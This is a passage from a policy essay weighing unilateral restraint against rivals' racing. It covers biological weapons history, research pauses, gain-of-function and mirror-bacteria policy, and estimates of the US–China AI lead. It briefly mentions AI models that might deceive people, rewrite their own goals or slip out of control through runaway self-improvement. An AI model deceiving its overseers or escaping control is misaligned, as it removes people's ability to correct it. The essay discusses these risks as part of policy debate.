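The 1969 decision looks better partly because the Cold War ended without a war in Europe. If one had broken out, NATO troops might have faced weapons for which they had no vaccines. Even then, the main problem would have been the lack of defences.

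### Did American deception keep the Soviet programme going?

However, from about 1965 the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. One of the agents was Dmitri Polyakov, an officer in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States had stopped its germ weapons programme, the messages included a claim that it was still running one in secret.

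The National Security Council and the CIA found out in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Nobody seems to know whether the Americans ever sent a correction. A few months later, the Central Committee approved the expansion.

Garthoff noted in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that Soviet leaders had stepped up their work on biological weapons after the false reports arrived. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, called the deception "a horrendous mistake". They thought it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of their book by the Federation of American Scientists.

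By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. He had interviewed former officials and the scientists who ran the programme. In slides he prepared in 2013, posted by the University of Maryland (2019), he noted that none of his informants had ever heard of the deception. It also does not appear in the Politburo documents or in any account he had seen of the 1971 memorandum or decision.

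The documents he obtained don't mention the deception, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. His informants' ignorance of it isn't conclusive either, since very few people took part in decisions at that level. But the expansion is easy to explain without the deception. Ovchinnikov wanted funds, Smirnov wanted to save his programme, and the Soviet military habitually copied American technology.

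Soviet officials were already inclined to distrust Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation through former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons, but the officers never offered evidence. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew this was false, but that their agencies often exaggerated American strength to win funds for the military.

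So the deception was probably a minor cause at most, but it still makes the case a poor test of how Moscow would have responded to restraint it believed in. The Soviet programme is weaker evidence that rivals always cheat, because the United States had been telling Moscow that the Americans were cheating too.

### Why the argument fails for germ weapons

The response condition was true. The argument only needs the Soviet Union to have continued its biological weapons program after the United States stopped, and the Soviet Union sped up. American restraint may have encouraged this, since Leitenberg's slides list the chance to gain a one-sided advantage among the possible Soviet motives.

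The United States also gave up its entire lead in biological weapons, but this did not weaken it overall, because its military strength depended on other things. Continuing the research might have made the country less safe in the long run by helping poorer countries build the same weapons. A larger stockpile would also have made an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk more likely. The argument therefore fails on the stakes condition, since falling behind did less harm than carrying on would have. In the terms of the game theory section, holding back was the better choice even against a rival who was certain to race.

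The alternatives condition is less clear. The treaty as signed did not restrain the Soviet Union, which cheated for roughly the whole time it was a party. Inspections might have done better. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles. Leitenberg learned, to his surprise, that it did so because Soviet leaders expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons, then being negotiated, to bring foreign inspectors to their sites. They planned to destroy only the stocks and keep the research, and the military delayed even the destruction until 1989. Still, the prospect of inspections led Soviet leaders to discuss destroying the stocks, which the biological weapons treaty, with no inspectors, had not done.

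### The recombinant DNA pause

Research on dangerous germs is often dual-use, meaning that its results can be used to help or to harm. In the early 1970s American scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had done much to invent the technique and had a lot to lose by waiting. The following February about 150 people, including Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should still wait.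 The American government issued detailed guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, and other countries adopted their own rules.

As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world kept to the pause. It lasted only about seven months, few groups could do the experiments, and those groups relied on one another for materials. Cohen had asked colleagues who wanted his materials to promise not to use them in certain experiments.

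The one large exception was the Soviet Union, which was building a weapons programme on the same techniques without Western scientists knowing. Nobody has shown that its scientists did any of the postponed experiments during those months, but a promise among academics would hardly have stopped them.

The argument about rivals came up mostly after Asilomar, when Congress considered turning the guidelines into law and some scientists warned that strict rules would drive the research abroad. The rules did affect who won some races. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, the British biological defence centre, to find a secure enough laboratory. The company Genentech won that race with synthetic DNA, which the rules did not cover. But Genentech was also American, and the United States came to dominate the biotechnology industry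 despite the rules.

### Bird flu and the funding pause

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, after an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

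Both team leaders and several researchers in China signed. No signatory is known to have broken the pause. One signatory, Hualan Chen of Harbin, published related experiments with hybrid flu viruses in May 2013, four months after the pause ended. It's unclear how much of that work took place during the pause.

When the researchers ended the pause, they argued that the world had to prepare because nature might produce such a virus anyway. The rival in this argument is evolution, which does not pause, so the response condition is true. But the research must also improve vaccines or surveillance enough to justify the risk of a leak, and scientists still disagree about whether it does.

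On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous or more contagious. About twenty projects had to stop, although officials later exempted roughly half. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review system replaced it.

Defenders of the research warned that it would move to countries with looser rules. No other government announced a matching pause, and some related work did continue abroad. In 2017 researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology published experiments that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. But the American government had paid for some of this work through a New York non-profit, EcoHealth Alliance. American officials had decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover the project, a decision critics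 have disputed. (Whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic is a separate, unresolved question.) The case therefore gives only limited support to the claim that others will do the work anyway, because the United States was helping to fund it.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in China and other countries of concern, and to suspend it at home until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly, and doctors can treat it.

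The new policy, released in July 2026, ends federal funding for seven kinds of research, whereas earlier governments had reviewed such projects more strictly. The banned work includes making pathogens more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, and reviving extinct ones. An independent board will judge doubtful cases, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for five years. Extending the ban to privately funded work would require a new law.

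Few of the leading objections concerned rivals. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, told reporters that the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to scare people away from all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, saw one merit in the policy, that it might help bring other countries up to American safety standards.

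The United States did not wait for other countries to act. Its policy states that such research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", although it also states that the United States must keep its lead in biotechnology. About two months later, Trump refused to slow down AI because "whoever wins AI, wins". The two positions are consistent if he thinks that no country gains an advantage by making the most contagious flu.

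It's too early to say whether other countries will follow. The United States can impose conditions on foreign laboratories that want its money, but not on others, including those it has just stopped funding.

### Mirror bacteria

Most of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA is made of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least a decade.

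In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists came from several countries, including China, India and Japan. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The scientists asked funders not to support work on creating mirror bacteria, but they wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, since some may make good drugs.

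Mirror life is the only one of these cases in which people stopped before anyone had the technology. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal money for it, but no government had banned the research by law as of a 虎嗅网 article that September. Scientists disagree about whether a ban would be premature. The claim that others would go ahead has played little part in the debate so far, and no laboratory is publicly trying to build a mirror bacterium.

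| Case | Did others carry on? | Did the pause spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Only, perhaps, the secret Soviet weapons programme | Yes, worldwide |
| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Nobody is known to have done so | Yes, among the leading flu laboratories |
| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Yes, in part with American money | No |
| US order and funding ban, 2025 onwards | Too early to say | Not so far |
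| Mirror bacteria, 2024 onwards | Nobody is known to be trying | Yes, from scientists to the US government |

The pauses that spread were the ones that researchers in several countries agreed among themselves. The two that the American government imposed on its own grant holders did not spread, though the second is recent. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the researchers had also chosen to pause work that was easier to give up. Researchers in a small field where everyone knows everyone else can also watch one another, while a government cannot easily watch foreign laboratories.

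The response condition was therefore false for the recombinant DNA and H5N1 pauses, apart from possible secret work, and seems to be false so far for mirror bacteria. It was partly true for the 2014 pause. The lead condition hardly applied, because a delay of a few months or a year did the leading laboratories little harm. Asilomar is also good evidence against the alternatives condition, since an agreement among scientists worked with little burden, though it would not have held back a state that wanted a weapon.

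### Why some things are easier to give up

Suppose a rival has a dangerous technology, or soon will. Let *v* be what the technology would be worth to us if there were no rival, *l* the harm from the rival's version that we could prevent by having our own, and *r* the danger of our own version. We should build our own only if *v* + *l* is greater than *r*.

*l* includes only the harm that we would avoid by keeping up, though people who use the argument often treat it as all the harm that the rival could do. Soviet anthrax could have killed a great many people, yet *l* was close to zero for the United States, because the nuclear arsenal already protected everyone whom American anthrax would have protected. Similarly, a contagious flu virus that leaked from a foreign laboratory would reach us whether or not we had made one too, and making one would add a second chance of a leak. Anything useful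 that we might learn from the work belongs to *v*. For mirror bacteria, *v* is small, *l* is about zero and *r* might be enormous, so we should not build them even if a rival did.

People can disagree about these quantities. Nixon thought germ weapons were worth little, while the Soviet leadership decided two years later to spend heavily on them. Moscow feared the United States and China, whose population was much larger. A technology of little use to a country can also be worth a great deal to the people who ask for the money. For Ovchinnikov, *v* included the budget for a neglected science.

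AI is much harder to give up than any of these. Companies already earn a great deal from it, so *v* is large, whereas no business depended on mirror bacteria. People disagree about the size of *l*. A country with better models could probably defend itself better against a rival's cyberattacks or AI-guided weapons. Better models would protect it much less against a rival's AI system that its own makers could not control.

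## How much of the American lead would slowing down use up?

Nixon could give up the whole American lead in germ weapons because the country's safety rested on other weapons. Few people think the United States could give up its lead in AI as safely. The lead condition therefore depends on how long that lead is and how much of it a particular restraint would use up. Recent estimates of the lead in AI models range from two to ten months, while a comparison of the largest data centres suggests a lead of more than two years.

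### Turning test scores into months

Most estimates start from benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. An analyst takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first did as well. The time between the two dates is the lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to open-weight models and to closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a rough measure of China's. On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index designed to compare models over time, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before.

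The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day each day since, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Estimates of the gap made just after a Chinese release will therefore be lower than those made just before the next one.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, smooths out this effect by averaging over several months. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That was about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had put the lag at around three months, according to its *Open-weight models*.

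Another measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to such data from the evaluator METR and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but small errors in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

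Some people say the American lead is disappearing. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but he does not explain how the gap was measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* supports part of this claim. Its calculations, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and the later DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind.

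Most of that fall happened within weeks, however, around the start of 2025. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released that January, 130 days behind, or a little over four months. The general indexes have mostly shown lags of two to six months since then, with little sign that the lead has kept shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might even fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

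### Why the estimates disagree

The lag varies by ability, and Chinese models are further behind at hacking than on general indexes. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Two governments tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that it probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release. But it was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models", and weaker than models already on the market, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat smaller gap. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2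 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. So the lead in hacking has narrowed more recently than the lead on general tests.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, or on similar ones, which raises its score more than its ability. If developers of open models do this more than other developers, the private benchmarks give the better estimate. But the private benchmarks may instead cover skills at which open models are weaker.

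Old benchmarks also become useless once every good model gets nearly full marks. Raschka therefore used an index that keeps scores comparable over the years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, instead divided the history of open models into eras and used the benchmarks that people relied on in each one.

These methods can't measure unreleased models. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the company that makes the GLM models, argued in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep many models private, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and some of their released ones, such as ByteDance's Doubao, are closed. The public lag understates the American lead only if American companies hold their models back for longer. If they typically take three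 months longer than Chinese companies to release a finished model, a public lag of four months means a real lead of seven.

Delaying a release need not shorten the real lead. A company that tests a finished model for two months before selling it looks two months less advanced than it is. If it uses the model internally during those months to help develop the next one, it loses sales but not much progress.

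### The lead in computing capacity

China is much further behind in computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They worked out its capacity as follows:

1. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use.
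2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as spinning fans and water vapour, and concluded that three of four were.
3. They used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate which chips would fill them. They arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these into H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as the standard unit. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the total is about 81,000.

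The estimate is highly uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. The ratio would be about 31 at the low end of the range and 8 at the high end.

Epoch AI has also tracked the size of the world's largest AI data centre, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record that month was about 80,000 H100s, almost exactly what Horinger had in November 2026, so by this measure Horinger is about 27 months behind. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100s there in early 2028. The record had passed that size by February 2025, so the site would then be about three years behind.

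One site is a poor measure of a whole country, and national comparisons vary widely:

- The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives the United States about seven times China's compute.
- Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January conference that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones.
- Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia.

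Wang's figure covers all the capacity in each country, Lin's covers only what the laboratories can use, and Somala and Bye's covers only what two chipmakers produce. Counting only Huawei's chips also misses much of China's capacity. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions, nearly nine times the current power of Horinger's computers.

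Spending is a cruder measure, but it also suggests an American lead. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

China has perhaps a seventh of America's compute, but its models are only months behind, partly because American advances also help Chinese developers. A follower can repeat a known result with fewer chips than the leader needed to find it. If the United States stopped, the lag between models would be a fair guide to how soon China could catch up, but a worse guide to how fast it could go further, because Chinese developers would then have to make new advances themselves with less compute. Lin said that meeting customers' daily demand already takes up most of their compute and leaves little for research.

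Speakers at the same conference put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, assuming the leaders didn't slow down. Company scientists who want more chips may have a reason to stress the shortage. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and pointed to how quickly Chinese firms took the lead in electric cars.

### Who uses AI the most?

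Graylin thinks that being months ahead in models matters less than how widely a country uses AI. He writes that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as the American models they nearly match.

He makes the same point about the armed forces. Certifying a model for secret military work can take the United States more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. If so, the planners were using a model much further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one. A six-month pause in training would make little difference to the armed forces if they would not have received the new model for a year anyway.

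Graylin's point is weaker for hacking. An intelligence agency or a criminal can use a better model as soon as it is available, so the lag on cyber benchmarks is probably a closer measure of the advantage that matters there.

A pause in training would not stop anyone from making better use of existing models, but rules on how AI is used might. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that such rules could do more damage to America's position than safety rules. His example is Colorado's 2024 law, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess every year whether it discriminates. He expects the law to discourage small organisations from using AI, and thinks China is counting on its advantage in applications to make up for weaker models.

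### The cost of each restraint

Alexander estimates that safety rules would add 1 or 2% to training costs. He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, and supposes that a company might spend $25 million on similar work. That would be at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, so he raised the figure tenfold to 1%. He allowed perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location.

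By his rule of thumb, ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years, so a 2% increase in cost is worth three to six days of lead. The table compares this with other restraints, for leads of three, six and nine months.

| Restraint | Time lost | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 3–6 days | 3–7% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
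| One 14-day wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| A one-month audit during which other work stops | 1 month | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| A 14-day wait for every new model, over one year | about 45 days | 49% | 25% | 16% |
| Six-month pause | 6 months | 200% | 100% | 67% |
| One-year pause | 12 months | 400% | 200% | 133% |
| Two-year pause | 24 months | 800% | 400% | 267% |

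A share above 100% means the rival ends up ahead. The fourth row assumes a company would otherwise produce a new generation of models every 100 days.

The table assumes that every American company obeys, that China's pace does not change, and that nothing useful happens while work is stopped. These assumptions probably overstate how much of the lead a slowdown would use up. During a six-month pause in training, for example, companies might go on building data centres. At the recent rate, the largest would have about 1.8 times as much compute by the end, which the companies could use to make up some of the lost time. A pause that scared off investors would instead set them back further.

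Even so, a six-month pause would use up most or all of the lead by most measures, and a pause of a year or more would be longer than every estimate of the lead based on test scores. A pause that long would fit within the lead only if a shortage of compute slowed China greatly once it had no leader to follow. The lead condition therefore probably holds for a long unilateral pause, but it doesn't hold for safety rules that cause as little delay as Alexander expects, even if the lead is only three months.

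Some rules might even lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and theft is one way Chinese companies might catch up.

### Do small delays add up?

Alexander considers the objection that every little bit counts. His estimate might be too low by a factor of ten, so that one rule adds 10% to the cost of training, and there might be ten such rules. He answers that other decisions matter far more, above all whether to sell China advanced chips. That is a good reason to worry about chips first, but it does not show that ten such rules would be harmless. Together they would double the cost of training. By his own rule of thumb, that would use up about four to seven months, which could be the whole lead.

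Recurring delays also add up. If every American company adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, they would lose about 45 days a year, enough to use up a six-month lead in four years if China kept its pace. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the lead would last only one year.

If AI speeds up its own development, losing a month of the lead would also mean losing a larger advantage in ability than it does today. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, a six-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks about twice as long as the follower's can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

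Progress may already have sped up. On the index that Raschka used, the best closed model scored between 323 and 337 in early June 2026, about 337 at the start of September, and 368 in early December. The top score rose by at most about 14 points in the first twelve weeks and about 31 in the next thirteen. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and a point may represent a different amount of progress at the top of the index than lower down. But if the speed-up is real and continues, a three-month lag in 2027 will mean a larger difference in ability than it did in 2026.

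Faster progress also favours restraint in one way, because a shorter lead then gives the same advantage. A country that wants its models to handle tasks twice as long as its rival's needs a lead of 5.5 months at the present rate, but only two months if task length doubles every two months. It could then give up four months of a six-month lead and still have about the same advantage as now. So faster AI progress doesn't always mean that a country can delay less.

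The exception is a runaway, in which the speed of research depends on how good the AI already is. Whoever reached that stage first would pull away, and a leader still waiting might never catch up. A two-week delay could matter a great deal then, though it would matter very little a year earlier. Going fast is also riskiest for a developer at this stage, because its systems would be changing faster than people could test them.

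### The lead as a reserve for safety

Amodei's answer to this difficulty is to use part of the lead for safety, as in his example of six months out of two years. In the same 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". But he thought a country could still be careful if it widened its lead. It can do that by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but speeding up leaves less time for care. He therefore preferred to hold the rival back with export controls, though he warned that this might prove futile.

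The two-year lead was hypothetical, and America does not have one now except perhaps in compute. Using the same quarter of its actual lead would give it about three weeks on Raschka's figure, seven weeks on Epoch AI's estimate for cyber abilities, and ten weeks on a nine-month estimate. The lead alone is too short for the proposed extra year or two of safety work, so the plan depends on lengthening the lead or getting China to slow down too.

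A government or company that wants to use the lead to slow down also has to choose the right moment. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and wants to keep three months of that lead. It could stop once for the other three months, about as long as it takes to produce one generation of models if a generation takes 100 days. If the third generation from now is the dangerous one, companies that stop at the first will have used those months to study models that could teach them little, which is similar to Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023. If they wait until the fourth, the dangerous models will already exist.

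Saving the lead until there is better evidence of danger is a bad plan, though an obvious one, because the lead may shrink even if companies use none of it for safety. In 2025 Amodei told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to produce compelling evidence of danger, and he expected to learn a lot within a year and a half. But R1 showed that Chinese developers could match a new American method in about four months. Nobody can be sure how much of the lead is left, either, because reasonable estimates differ by a factor of three and the companies' best models are private.

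Developers could avoid guessing the date by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown. They might stop, for example, when a model passes a certain test of hacking ability or does a certain share of its developer's research. Amodei's proposed safety checkpoints work roughly this way. The plan needs tests that detect the danger before it arrives, and the leading American companies must accept the same triggers. If some don't, they will keep pushing the frontier forward, and the country will gain little time for safety.

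## Would China slow down if the United States did?

The estimates of how quickly a slowdown would erase the American lead assume that China would keep its present pace. To do that, the Chinese government and companies would have to want to continue and be able to advance as fast without new American models to learn from. Public statements suggest that they would want to continue, at least if the United States slowed down alone, but it's much less clear that they could maintain their pace.

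### What Chinese officials and advisers say

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman published essays about the speed of AI progress, in which both said their companies had slowed some of their own work. Two days later, at a forum on AI governance held by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Gao Wen said that "development is paramount". Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national committee that advises on AI strategy. He thought regulators should make AI trustworthy but not hold it back over any single worry. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises his remarks from a South China Morning Post report. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

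But Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement is aimed at similar systems. The panel agreed that the industry is already dealing with self-improvement. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who moderated, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, it would be hard to apply Gao's exception before a dangerous system existed.

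*China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) presents the remarks as the position of China's research establishment, but they were not a government statement, and the state news agency Xinhua left the dispute out of its report on the forum.

On 8 December, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked about Amodei's statement that the United States should join a verifiable global pause that included China. She called for a global framework based on broad consensus and for measures to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). In the remarks the article quotes, she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

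Beijing had been harsher in September, when Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter limits on China's chip supply in the same essay. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, another spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The change in tone would make sense if Beijing objects more to the terms than to restraint itself. But two press briefings are weak evidence, and a polite answer doesn't commit Beijing to slowing down.

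### Is a slowdown a way to contain China?

Many Chinese commentators doubt that American companies would slow down, just as Americans who make this argument doubt that China would. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

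In June, Anthropic called for leading laboratories to slow or pause together. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai responded with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which points out that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public three days before the call. The centre also doubts that anyone could verify a pause, since companies can train models secretly in private data centres and a treaty could not cover thousands of start-ups. American opponents of a treaty raise the same practical problems.

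The charge of containment has some basis. Amodei wants the democracies to widen their lead while they slow down, so his plan would require China to stay behind and do without the chips it needs to catch up. In the ABC News report, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that is also restricting China's access to computing power. China's rejection of that plan is weak evidence that it would reject equal limits on both countries.

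### What does Beijing want from AI?

China's president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should upgrade traditional industries and create new ones (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He praised the "AI Plus" initiative, which is meant to spread AI through the economy, and did not mention artificial general intelligence. He wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

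*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives four analysts' accounts of the conference. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories use "AGI" to mean a system smart enough to do human work, and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Local leaders provide offices, some compute and political access, and are judged on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. DeepSeek comes closer to the American idea of a race. It is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and is choosing its research with AGI in mind.

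A government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy would lose less from a limit on the largest training runs, because factories and hospitals could keep adopting existing models. But Chinese regulators do not yet seem to see a reason to accept such a limit. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" means security and control over information. The leading laboratories treat it as a matter of compliance. Graylin expects proposals based on the risk of losing control of AI to make little progress, and thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. The game theory section discusses the same problem of a rival that sees too little danger to stop.

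Beijing does restrain its AI companies for its own reasons. Chinese developers must pass a government review of safety and content before they release a model (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*), although the rules don't cover later changes to the model. Graylin cites press reports from July that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

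### Chinese scientists who want limits

Some of China's best-known computer scientists see a reason to slow down. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported support for the letter among other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong.

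Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation pivotal but expect it to face substantial domestic obstacles.

MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, chose these quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. The officials it quotes want global rules, and one of them, the ambassador Zhang Jun, said in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". But none of them offers to slow Chinese development. The scientists' warnings show that people in China also worry about AI and that those who do have some standing there, but Gao Wen, who takes the other side, has at least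 as much.

Chinese leaders have said nothing to suggest that China would follow if the United States slowed down alone. Their statements don't settle whether China would accept a mutual limit, partly because Washington has not formally offered one.

### How a leader's progress reaches a follower

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, even if it didn't want to, because some of its speed comes from American progress. That progress reaches Chinese developers in at least six ways.

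In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Anyone could read the paper and build one. American companies now publish much less about their best models, so their methods spread less through published papers than they used to.

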